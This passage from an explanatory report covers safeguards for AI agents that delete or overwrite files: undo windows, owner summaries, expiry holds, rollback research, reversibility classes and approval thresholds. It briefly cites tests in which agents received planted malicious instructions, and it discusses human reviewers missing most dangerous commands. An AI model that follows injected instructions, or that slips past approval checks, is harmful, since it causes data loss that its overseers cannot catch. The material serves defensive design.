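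These heuristics can't detect when a program requests the deletion of the wrong object, which is why they missed Facebook's two-year video bug. They also miss the error when an agent mistakes a folder of tax records for drafts and requests its deletion, because the system correctly deletes the folder and everything that belongs with it.

### A summary for the data's owner

Often only the people who use a folder know whether they still need it, so the firm has to ask them. The firm should regularly send a summary of deletions to the people who own or use the data, even if somebody else gave the agent its task. Like the comparison against the instruction, the summary should use the storage system's log.

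People's usual ways of reviewing an agent's work are poorly suited to catching mistaken deletions. Participants in *When Should Users Check?* typically looked at the final screenshot and went through the history only if something looked wrong. After a mistaken deletion, the screenshot shows a tidy drive, so a user would have little reason to check the history. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) describes people checking the agent's output, such as rows in a spreadsheet or messages in a chat, but a deleted folder leaves no such output.

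A clearer display may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people checked an agent's work on question-answering tasks. With the usual step-by-step record, they missed small but important errors. A new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully affect their accuracy.

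The summary should therefore contain questions about individual items instead of a description of the whole job. An entry might read: "The agent deleted 'misc_2019' (60 files, last opened in January by the accountant). You can restore it until 4 April. Do you still need it?" The possible answers are "yes", "no" and "not sure". Items last opened about a year ago should go near the top, since they may be annual records.

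A summary can catch mistakes that no rule describes. It misses items the recipient doesn't recognise, and it fails if it goes to someone who has left the firm. Warning signs include recipients who never answer or who answer "no" to everything within seconds.

### A last look before the purge

A final review can use evidence that didn't exist on the day of the deletion. Since then, someone may have tried to open the file, reported a broken link or answered "not sure" to the summary. If the window is 30 days, restoring takes three days and the reviewer needs two days to read the list, the review has to start by day 25. If the review is weekly, each session should cover items 18 to 25 days old.

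Nobody can carefully review 12,000 deletions a quarter, so the review list should include only items that the firm couldn't recreate and whose owner hasn't confirmed the deletion. The reviewer should open the files, because a name such as "misc_2019" will look no more important on day 25 than it did on day 1. A reviewer who didn't approve the original clean-up is also less likely to repeat the misjudgment.

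The final review can't save an item that looks worthless to everyone until next January. If the reviewer approves every list, the review has probably become a formality, particularly if people later ask for items that the reviewer let expire.

### Why silence proves little

People may ignore these summaries and reviews. Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that manual review can become habitual. According to Hyrax, human testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight as spot-checking and heuristic judgement, not full review.

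But Hyrax also reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposes, which suggests they pay more attention to one substantial decision than to dozens of small ones. A weekly summary with five well-chosen questions has a better chance of getting their attention than a notice for every file.

Even a summary that people mostly ignore can save some data. In the earlier example, an agent made 12,000 deletions in three months, and about 240 of them were mistakes. If owners read 30 percent of the entries and recognise 70 percent of the mistakes they read about, they would object to about 50 of the mistaken deletions, or 21 percent.

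The other 190 mistakes would be among the 11,950 deletions that nobody objected to. An owner's silence after the summary lowers the chance that a deletion was a mistake only from 2 percent to 1.6 percent. The owner may have agreed with the deletion, but may also have been on holiday, failed to recognise the name or never received the message.

The system should record "no reply" separately from "confirmed" and never purge an item early just because nobody objected. The firm can also measure how often owners notice a wrong deletion. After telling staff that it runs such tests, it can delete 20 dummy folders with realistic names and include them in the summaries. If owners query three of them, the catch rate is about 15 percent, although with so few folders the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 38 percent.

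### Stopping the clock with an expiry hold

An expiry hold, which pauses the purge, matters most when someone reports a mistake near the end of the undo period. Suppose a deleted client folder stays recoverable for seven days, a colleague reports it missing on day 6, and the investigation takes three days. Without a hold, the folder would be purged before the investigation ended.

| Day | Without a hold | With a hold |
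|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent deletes the folder | The agent deletes the folder |
| 6 | A colleague reports the folder missing, and an investigation starts | The colleague places a hold, and an investigation starts |
| 7 | The system purges the folder | The folder remains recoverable |
| 9 | The investigator confirms the mistake, but can't restore anything | The investigator confirms the mistake, and an administrator restores the folder |

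Without the hold, the purge would happen two days before anyone knew for certain that the deletion was a mistake, so even an instant restoration would be too late. The hold works because someone can place it on suspicion alone.

With a gradual error, the loss grows during the investigation. Suppose an agent deleted 20 files a day from day 0 to day 6, and each file can be restored for seven days. The files from days 0, 1 and 2 expire on days 7, 8 and 9, so 60 of the 140 files are gone by the end of the investigation.

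The hold should come before the diagnosis because nobody knows how long the diagnosis will take. At Google Music, engineers switched off the deletion program before they had found its bug, and they began recovering tracks while colleagues were still following a false lead. A mistaken hold also costs little: even for the earlier agent that deletes 208 gigabytes a day, keeping a week's deletions for three extra days costs about $3 at two cents per gigabyte a month.

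Anyone who notices a problem should be able to place a hold, including a junior employee at the weekend. An automatic check can also place one, and so can the agent if it realises it has made a mistake. Only a named administrator, never the agent, should be able to lift a hold. Each hold needs an end date, perhaps 14 days away, which the administrator can extend after reviewing the case. A hold should not cover data subject to a confirmed erasure request unless the firm has a legal reason to keep it.

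**What it must cover.** The first missing file is rarely a good guide to the extent of the damage. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that change through experience, argues that the completeness of a recovery depends on everything discovered downstream of the fault, not just the first object that someone reported. For a suspected deletion, the hold should include:

- everything the agent deleted or overwrote in the same job, and in earlier jobs with the same instructions;
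- deletions by any other agents that it delegated work to;
- backups and older versions that the system would otherwise replace during the investigation;
- the audit log and the agent's record of the session;
- the agent's saved notes and rules, since a note such as "folders called misc contain drafts" could cause the same mistake next month.

Many products have no hold command, and in Google Cloud, lengthening the retention period doesn't protect files that have already been deleted. The owner can instead restore or copy everything suspect to a place the agent can't reach, and sort it out later. If the window is seven days and copying takes 20 hours, a report that arrives six days after the deletion leaves four hours to start the job. The owner should practise this before an incident, because the time it takes determines how soon a mistake has to be detected.

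### Rolling back an agent during its run

Researchers have also developed ways for agents to undo their own work. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the agent's working context and the files in its workspace as a checkpoint each time the model makes a decision. When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the files and context, adds the note and lets the agent continue from there.

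In one test, an agent had to repair a software library and catalogue some images without changing six deliberately malformed ones. It ran the cataloguing program with the wrong setting and overwrote the six files. With AgentRewind, it returned to just before that step, recovered the original files without losing its repairs, and finished the task. An agent that couldn't rewind created new malformed files, but they didn't match the originals.

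Across 82 engineering tasks, AgentRewind, which rewinds both an agent's context and its files, raised the success rate of one combination of model and software from 62.2 to 87.8 percent. When the agent could rewind only its context, the rate fell to 43.9 percent. The file rewind covers only the workspace, so it can't undo a network request or a change in an outside service. AgentRewind also needs outside feedback to detect that work has stalled. In the main experiments, a checking program reported the first unmet requirement each time the agent submitted its work, but a firm's shared drive has no such program.

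*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that relies less on the agent's own judgment. A separate model reviews the work when the agent asks for help and at intervals that shorten when the work looks doubtful. If the interval can range from 5 to 25 steps and the reviewer rates urgency at 0.8 out of 1, the next review comes after 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 9 steps. The scheduled reviews can catch errors that the agent overlooks, but they stop when the task ends.

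Research on agents with lasting memory rarely deals with rollback. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviews 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. Only 27 described a way to roll back decisions based on faulty stored information, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required. The review doesn't cover the whole field, but the researchers searched specifically for work on rollback and control, so the low number is unlikely to be due to an oversight.

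Agent products offer rollback much more often, but its record in everyday use is discouraging. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) found that some form of rollback or undo was at least documented for 34 of 38 coding agents and other agent platforms. It also collected 128 public reports of people using recovery features in real work. Only 19 described a full recovery, including just 1 of the 15 reports about rollback. One user of the coding tool Aider undid a bad edit and also lost their own unsaved changes. In another tool, Kilo Code, reverting the main agent's edits left its sub-agents' edits in place. Most of the reports came from public bug trackers, where people seldom write about a recovery that worked, so these numbers aren't failure rates.

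Rolling back can also create new errors. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) shows that a restored agent can attach a genuine security scan to a file that the scan never examined. The paper also identifies unrecorded effects and mismatches with outside systems as recurring problems. Demand for undo is still high. In an enterprise survey the paper cites, 79 percent of respondents had reversed an agent's action.

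Even a perfect system for rolling back during the run would not have saved the tax folder. The agent finished on 5 March without any sign of failure, so it had no reason to return to an earlier checkpoint. If the firm had kept the checkpoint until January, restoring the whole workspace would have erased ten months of other people's work. The owner would have needed to restore only the tax folder, as an ordinary backup allows.

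The log of the run may be more useful after so long. In Hapuarachchi's collection, logs had the best record of any recovery feature, with 7 full recoveries in 25 reports and no outright failures, because they helped people work out what had gone wrong and repair it. If the firm keeps its logs for more than a year, the owner who notices in January that a folder is missing can find out what the agent deleted the previous March and which copy to look for.

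## Deciding which actions need approval first

A deletion that someone can undo for 30 days becomes permanent on day 31. By then it is too late to relabel it as irreversible and require approval, because the agent has already made the deletion. The owner has to decide before the agent acts whether the deletion needs approval, and can base that decision on coverage, the share of mistakes that people notice and repair within the recovery window.

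An agent can take an action without asking only if the action's coverage meets a target based on the possible loss. The system then lists the action for later review. If coverage falls short, the owner treats the action as permanent from the start, and a person has to approve it first.

### Setting the target

Suppose a firm can accept an average loss of *A* dollars a month from one kind of action. The agent makes *M* mistakes of that kind a month, and each costs *L* dollars if nobody can undo it. Then

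target coverage = 1 − A / (M × L)

If the result is zero or less, the firm can afford the mistakes even without an undo period.

If an agent makes 10,000 deletions a month and 0.1 percent are wrong, it makes 10 mistakes a month. In the invented distribution used earlier, a 30-day undo window would cover 90 percent of them, leaving one permanent mistake a month, while a seven-day window would cover 68 percent, leaving about three.

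If a permanent mistake costs $400 on average and the firm accepts losses of $500 a month, the target is 1 − 500/4,000, or 87.5 percent. The 30-day window meets this target, with an expected loss of $400 a month, but the seven-day window misses it, with an expected loss of $1,280. If each mistake cost $5,000, the target would be 99 percent and both windows would fail.

If permanent mistakes average one a month, more than a third of months will still have none, so a month without one is weak evidence that the rule is working. The formula also relies on averages, which don't suit a loss that could close the firm. A person should approve any action that could cause such a loss, whatever its coverage.

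Shi and DiFranzo also argue that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand, but they don't give a number. They recommend describing undo by its consequences. Restoring a local file, for example, doesn't withdraw a copy that the agent has already published.

tianpan.co's *The Expensive-to-Undo Tool Taxonomy* (2026) gives time-limited undo a class of its own. The agent acts automatically, and the user sees an undo option until the window closes. That suits a person who is watching the screen. But one class for every time limit would put an email held for five seconds beside a file kept for 90 days, so the owner still needs to work out whether anyone would notice a mistake in time.

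### The five Reversibility Classes

The most detailed scheme for labelling agents' actions by how reversible they are is *Reversibility Classes*, from Waghmare and Sufi's November 2026 preprint. A program assigns each action one of five classes before the agent takes it.

| Class | What it means | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
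| R1, restorable | The agent can put back exactly what was there before | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | No step can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without authorisation |

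R1 requires the three conditions for exact restoration given earlier: a complete record, the authority to restore it unaided and no outside observer. If only an administrator can retrieve a file after the trash has purged it, the purge isn't R1, even though the file still exists, because the agent can't restore the file alone.

A tool's record includes a base class that reflects the tool's broadest effect. Rules can lower the class for particular arguments, such as a database command that only reads data. If no rule matches, the base class applies. A tool without a record normally counts as R4.

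The scheme can take time into account in two places. A tool's record has an optional field for its undo window. A firm can also lower an action to R1 by saving the prior state first, if it declares what it will save, how to restore it and how long it will keep the copy. The software must confirm the save before the agent acts. If the save fails, the action returns to its original class.

The paper gives no rule for what happens to an action's class when the undo window or the saved copy expires, and it sets no minimum retention period. A firm could save a tax folder for one day, declare that period and let its agent delete the folder as an R1 action. Waghmare and Sufi list the expiry of saved data among the conditions they haven't tested. Their specification is a separate document, so an owner who adopts the classes should check it for an expiry rule and write one if it has none. That rule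 could apply the coverage target, so that an action counts as R1 only if the declared period covers enough mistakes.

### How far to trust the published classes

Waghmare and Sufi have published a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. These are draft judgments made with AI assistance.

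Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. The ratings matched the registry for 75 tools (51 percent), were more severe for 67 and were less severe for 6. For 139 of the tools, Sufi approved AI-proposed ratings in batches. The paper therefore doesn't present the 51 percent match as a measure of accuracy or as agreement between independent reviewers.

The disagreement was greatest over tools that the registry calls restorable, where it matters most for approval. The review included all 31 of them, and Sufi agreed about only one. The review reclassified 15 as compensable, 10 as hard to recover and 5 as irreversible. Some of the differences across the review came from assumptions about who can carry out a recovery and whether outsiders might see the change. An owner should therefore test an R1 tool under the firm's own settings before letting an agent use it without approval.

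Actions in a single class, such as "close tab", can also differ in how reversible they are. The researchers typed text into a web form, closed the browser tab and reopened it. Chromium and Firefox restored text from a plain text box, but Safari didn't. All three lost text typed in a richer editor. The testing methods differed, so the browser itself may not explain the whole difference.

### What standard tool annotations leave out

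MCP already has a way to describe a tool's risks. In a March post, Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that a developer can attach a display title and four yes-or-no hints to each tool:

- whether it only reads;
- whether its changes can destroy something;
- whether repeating the same call has no further effect;
- whether it deals with the outside world.

Software that runs an agent can use the hints to decide when to ask for confirmation. If a developer gives none, the standard's default for each hint is the riskier answer.

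The hints in Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema* have no field for a retention period, and the July revision changes listed in Model Context Protocol (2026) don't add one. Moving a file to a 90-day trash and erasing it permanently can therefore carry the same "destructive" hint.

Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints into reversibility classes for 481 tools to see how much the hints leave out. The resulting class differed from the registry's for 118 tools, or about a quarter. It was more severe for 85 and less severe for 33. No combination of hints could produce the compensable class.

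The hints and the registry disagree on whether the agent needs approval for 61 tools. Under the hints, the agent could use 20 tools without the approval that the registry requires, but would need approval for 41 that the registry lets it use freely. Since the registry is itself a draft, these numbers don't show which source was right.

A developer also can't know each customer's settings. One firm may keep deleted files for 90 days while another using the same storage tool has switched recovery off. An MCP interest group is examining whether the four hints are adequate and whether tools could supply some information when called. That would let a tool report the current undo period, if the group and the tool's developer chose to include it.

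Until then, an owner who controls both the tool and the agent's software can put the undo period in the tool's metadata, under a name such as "com.example/recovery-days". Ordinary MCP software will ignore a field it doesn't recognise, so the owner has to program the approval rule that uses it. The value also needs to come from a source the owner trusts, because, as Model Context Protocol warns, a server can claim to be read-only and delete files anyway.

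### Whether time enters "Revisable by Design"

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, classify actions by the structure of their effects. Their April paper deals with a user who changes the instructions while an agent is still working. It has four classes:

- An idempotent action, such as reading a file, changes nothing outside the agent.
- A reversible action has an exact inverse. The agent can delete a file that it has just created.
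- A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further step can make the result acceptable. The agent can send a correction to an email.
- An irreversible action has no affordable remedy. A settled payment is one example.

The name of the first class could mislead anyone who combines this scheme with MCP. In MCP, "idempotent" means that repeating a call has no further effect, which can be true of deleting a file.

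When the user changes the instructions, the paper's algorithm finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with them. It undoes or offsets the work from that point and keeps everything before it. In tests with the model DeepSeek-V3, this discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, while starting over discarded 11.41. A separate instance of the same model rated the results at 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

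The theory represents time as the order of events. A later change of instructions wastes more work, because by then the agent has taken more actions that it can't exactly reverse. In a simulation, the average number of discarded steps rose from 0 when the change came before any such action to 2.1 when it came after all of them.

But the theory doesn't include an undo window. Zhai and colleagues treat elapsed time as already spent and leave it out of their description of the agent's state, so an action that has an inverse keeps it indefinitely. This caused no problems in their tests, which used simulated tools with fixed classes in tasks of 12 to 15 steps.

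A clean-up that the owner questions 40 days later differs because, with a 30-day trash, the inverse existed when the agent acted but no longer does. To apply the theory to such cases, the owner could treat an action as reversible only until its detection deadline, *W* − *R*, and as irreversible after that.

### Classifying four actions

Suppose the firm accepts an average loss of $500 a month from each kind of action below. The number of mistakes and the losses are invented, but the coverage figures in the first and third rows come from the earlier calculations for a 30-day window.

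| Action | Mistakes made permanent without undo, per month | Loss from each | Target | Coverage | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a working file to a 30-day trash | 10 | $400 | 87.5% | 90% | Act, then list |
| Emptying that trash once a month | 1.5 | $400 | 17% | 0% | Ask first |
| Deleting an archive that people open once a year | 0.1 | $40,000 | 87.5% | 8% | Ask first |
| Overwriting a file that has no saved versions | 2 | $400 | 37.5% | 0% | Ask first |

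The first and third actions may use the same command and the same trash, and here they have the same target. They need different treatment because people would notice a missing working file much sooner than a missing archive. A rule based only on the command's name can't distinguish them. The owner could distinguish them by folder, or have the system ask for approval whenever an item has gone unopened for several months.

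Emptying the trash also removes the reason the owner let the agent delete files without asking, which was that people had 30 days to recover them. With 10 mistaken deletions a month, the trash holds at any moment about 1.5 that someone would still have noticed in time, and emptying it makes those permanent too. If administrators can recover purged files for a while, the owner may count that extra time, but only after confirming that an administrator would be available.

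Overwritten data has a recovery window only if the service keeps earlier versions. Once the owner turns versioning on, they can calculate coverage the same way as for a deletion. *Revoco*, an open-source tool for undoing agents' actions, classifies the same delete command in Amazon's cloud storage as recoverable if the storage container keeps versions and final if it doesn't.

An approval request should give the same details as an entry in the deletion summary: what the item holds, who last opened it and the date after which nobody could restore it.

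### When to reclassify an action

An action can lose the lighter treatment without any change to the agent. Anything that shortens the effective window, delays detection or slows the response can push coverage below the target. The owner should recalculate it after any of these changes:

- A changed retention setting. If an administrator cuts the trash from 30 days to seven to save storage, coverage in the first row of the table falls from 90 to 68 percent, and moving a file to the trash then needs approval.
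- A new tool route. An update may replace a click in the dashboard with an API call that has no recovery window, as at PocketOS. The new route starts as permanent until somebody has tested it.
- A slower review schedule. Suppose a reviewer catches 70 percent of mistakes each time and needs three days to read the list and restore an item. In a 30-day window, weekly lists allow at least three reviews, which catch 97 percent if they are independent. Lists every 30 days allow one at most, and the share falls to 63 percent.
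- A holiday. With a weekly list, two days to read it and one to restore, the slowest case takes 10 days. A 14-day window leaves four days spare, so a closure of more than four days can use them all up. The agent should start asking 10 days before such a closure and stop its clean-ups while nobody is there to answer.

An approval requirement covers only actions taken after it begins. If the firm moves to monthly reviews on 1 June, files the agent deleted in late May are already in the trash, and nobody approved their deletion. The owner should review them on the old schedule or copy them somewhere safe before the change takes effect.

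Some of this can happen automatically. Before an action, *Revoco* checks whether the conditions for undoing it still hold, and lowers the action's class if they don't. It can also run recovery drills, in which it carries out an action on a disposable item, reverses it and compares the result with the original. If a drill fails or becomes too old, *Revoco* stops treating that action as reversible. A drill can never raise an action's class above the one its developer declared.

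The tool also shows how much time remains before the next undo option closes. Its documentation doesn't describe comparing that time with how long people take to notice mistakes, so the owner would have to add the coverage test. The project is small, and its developer has tested only one of its eight groups of tools against a real system. It is therefore better as an example of such checks than as proof that they work in practice.

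Changes can also improve coverage, but the owner should be slower to drop an approval requirement in response. A longer undo window may apply only to items deleted after the change, as in Google Cloud, and a new review schedule may not be followed. The agent should keep asking for approval until someone has restored a test item near the end of the new window and the reviews have taken place on time.

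### Too many approval requests

This rule could produce more requests than anyone can read. If the 10,000 monthly deletions failed the target and the agent asked about each one, a reviewer who spent 10 seconds on every request would need 28 hours a month. Repeated prompts also make people less careful. In Anthropic's tests, human reviewers caught only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. At that rate, with a seven-day window, reviewing 10,000 requests would prevent about 0.4 permanent mistakes a month. Lengthening the window to 30 days would prevent 2.2 without any requests. The catch rate comes from coding commands and could be higher for office files, but it would have to reach about 69 percent for reviews to prevent as many permanent mistakes as the longer window.

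Reversibility labels alone may not reduce the number of approval requests. Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 1,209 recorded agent runs that contained no attack. Their system would have sent 1,904 requests, about 1.6 per run, compared with 1,895 under a simple rule requiring approval for every change. Only 119 of the 770 originally successful runs would have finished without a request. The runs came from one model, and the researchers didn't stop any agent to see how a refusal would change its work.

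Model Context Protocol reports that many developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and prefer to confine the agent to a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can damage. A sandbox helps with test files, but an agent that tidies the firm's real archive needs access to that archive.

An action can stop needing approval if the owner lengthens the undo period, sends the list of deletions sooner, or saves a copy before the agent acts. For example, deleting the annual archive needs approval while the archive's only protection is a 30-day trash. If the firm first makes a copy that the agent can't reach and keeps it for 13 months, somebody will probably try to open the archive while the copy still exists. The owner can then let the agent delete the archive without asking, as long as the expected date of use is reliable.

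This works well for clean-ups, where most of the requests concern files that the firm can copy or keep. It helps much less with actions that affect other people. Waghmare and Sufi found that saving files before the agent added to them removed only one of the 1,904 requests. About 96 percent of those requests came from tasks in retail, airlines and telecoms, and only additions to files qualified for a saved copy.

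Removing an approval request can also remove a chance to notice that an agent is following somebody else's instructions. In a separate set of 949 runs with planted malicious instructions, 14 requests were dropped because saved copies existed. All 14 files could have been restored in the simulation, but an unexpected request might have alerted someone to the planted instructions. An owner whose agent reads outside emails or web pages should keep some approval checks for this purpose, even where coverage is high.

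For actions that don't qualify for the lighter treatment, the owner can approve a limited amount in advance. Waghmare and Sufi allow a budget for compensable actions, and *Revoco* sets a ceiling on the total risk from actions that nobody can fully undo. In *Revoco*'s own simulation of six fraudulent bank transfers, four went through when the system relied on detecting a pattern. With a ceiling, one or two went through, depending on how low the ceiling was. A limit on purchases could work the same way, with the agent buying small items freely and asking once it has spent $200.

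The owner can also record why each action missed its target and use those reasons to reduce the remaining approval requests. If most of the requests come from one folder with a seven-day undo period, lengthening that period will remove more of them than any change to the approval screen. If most come from a slow review, adding a second reviewer may be enough. Where no such change is possible, the agent can put the whole job into one request and list first the few items whose loss people would take longest to notice.
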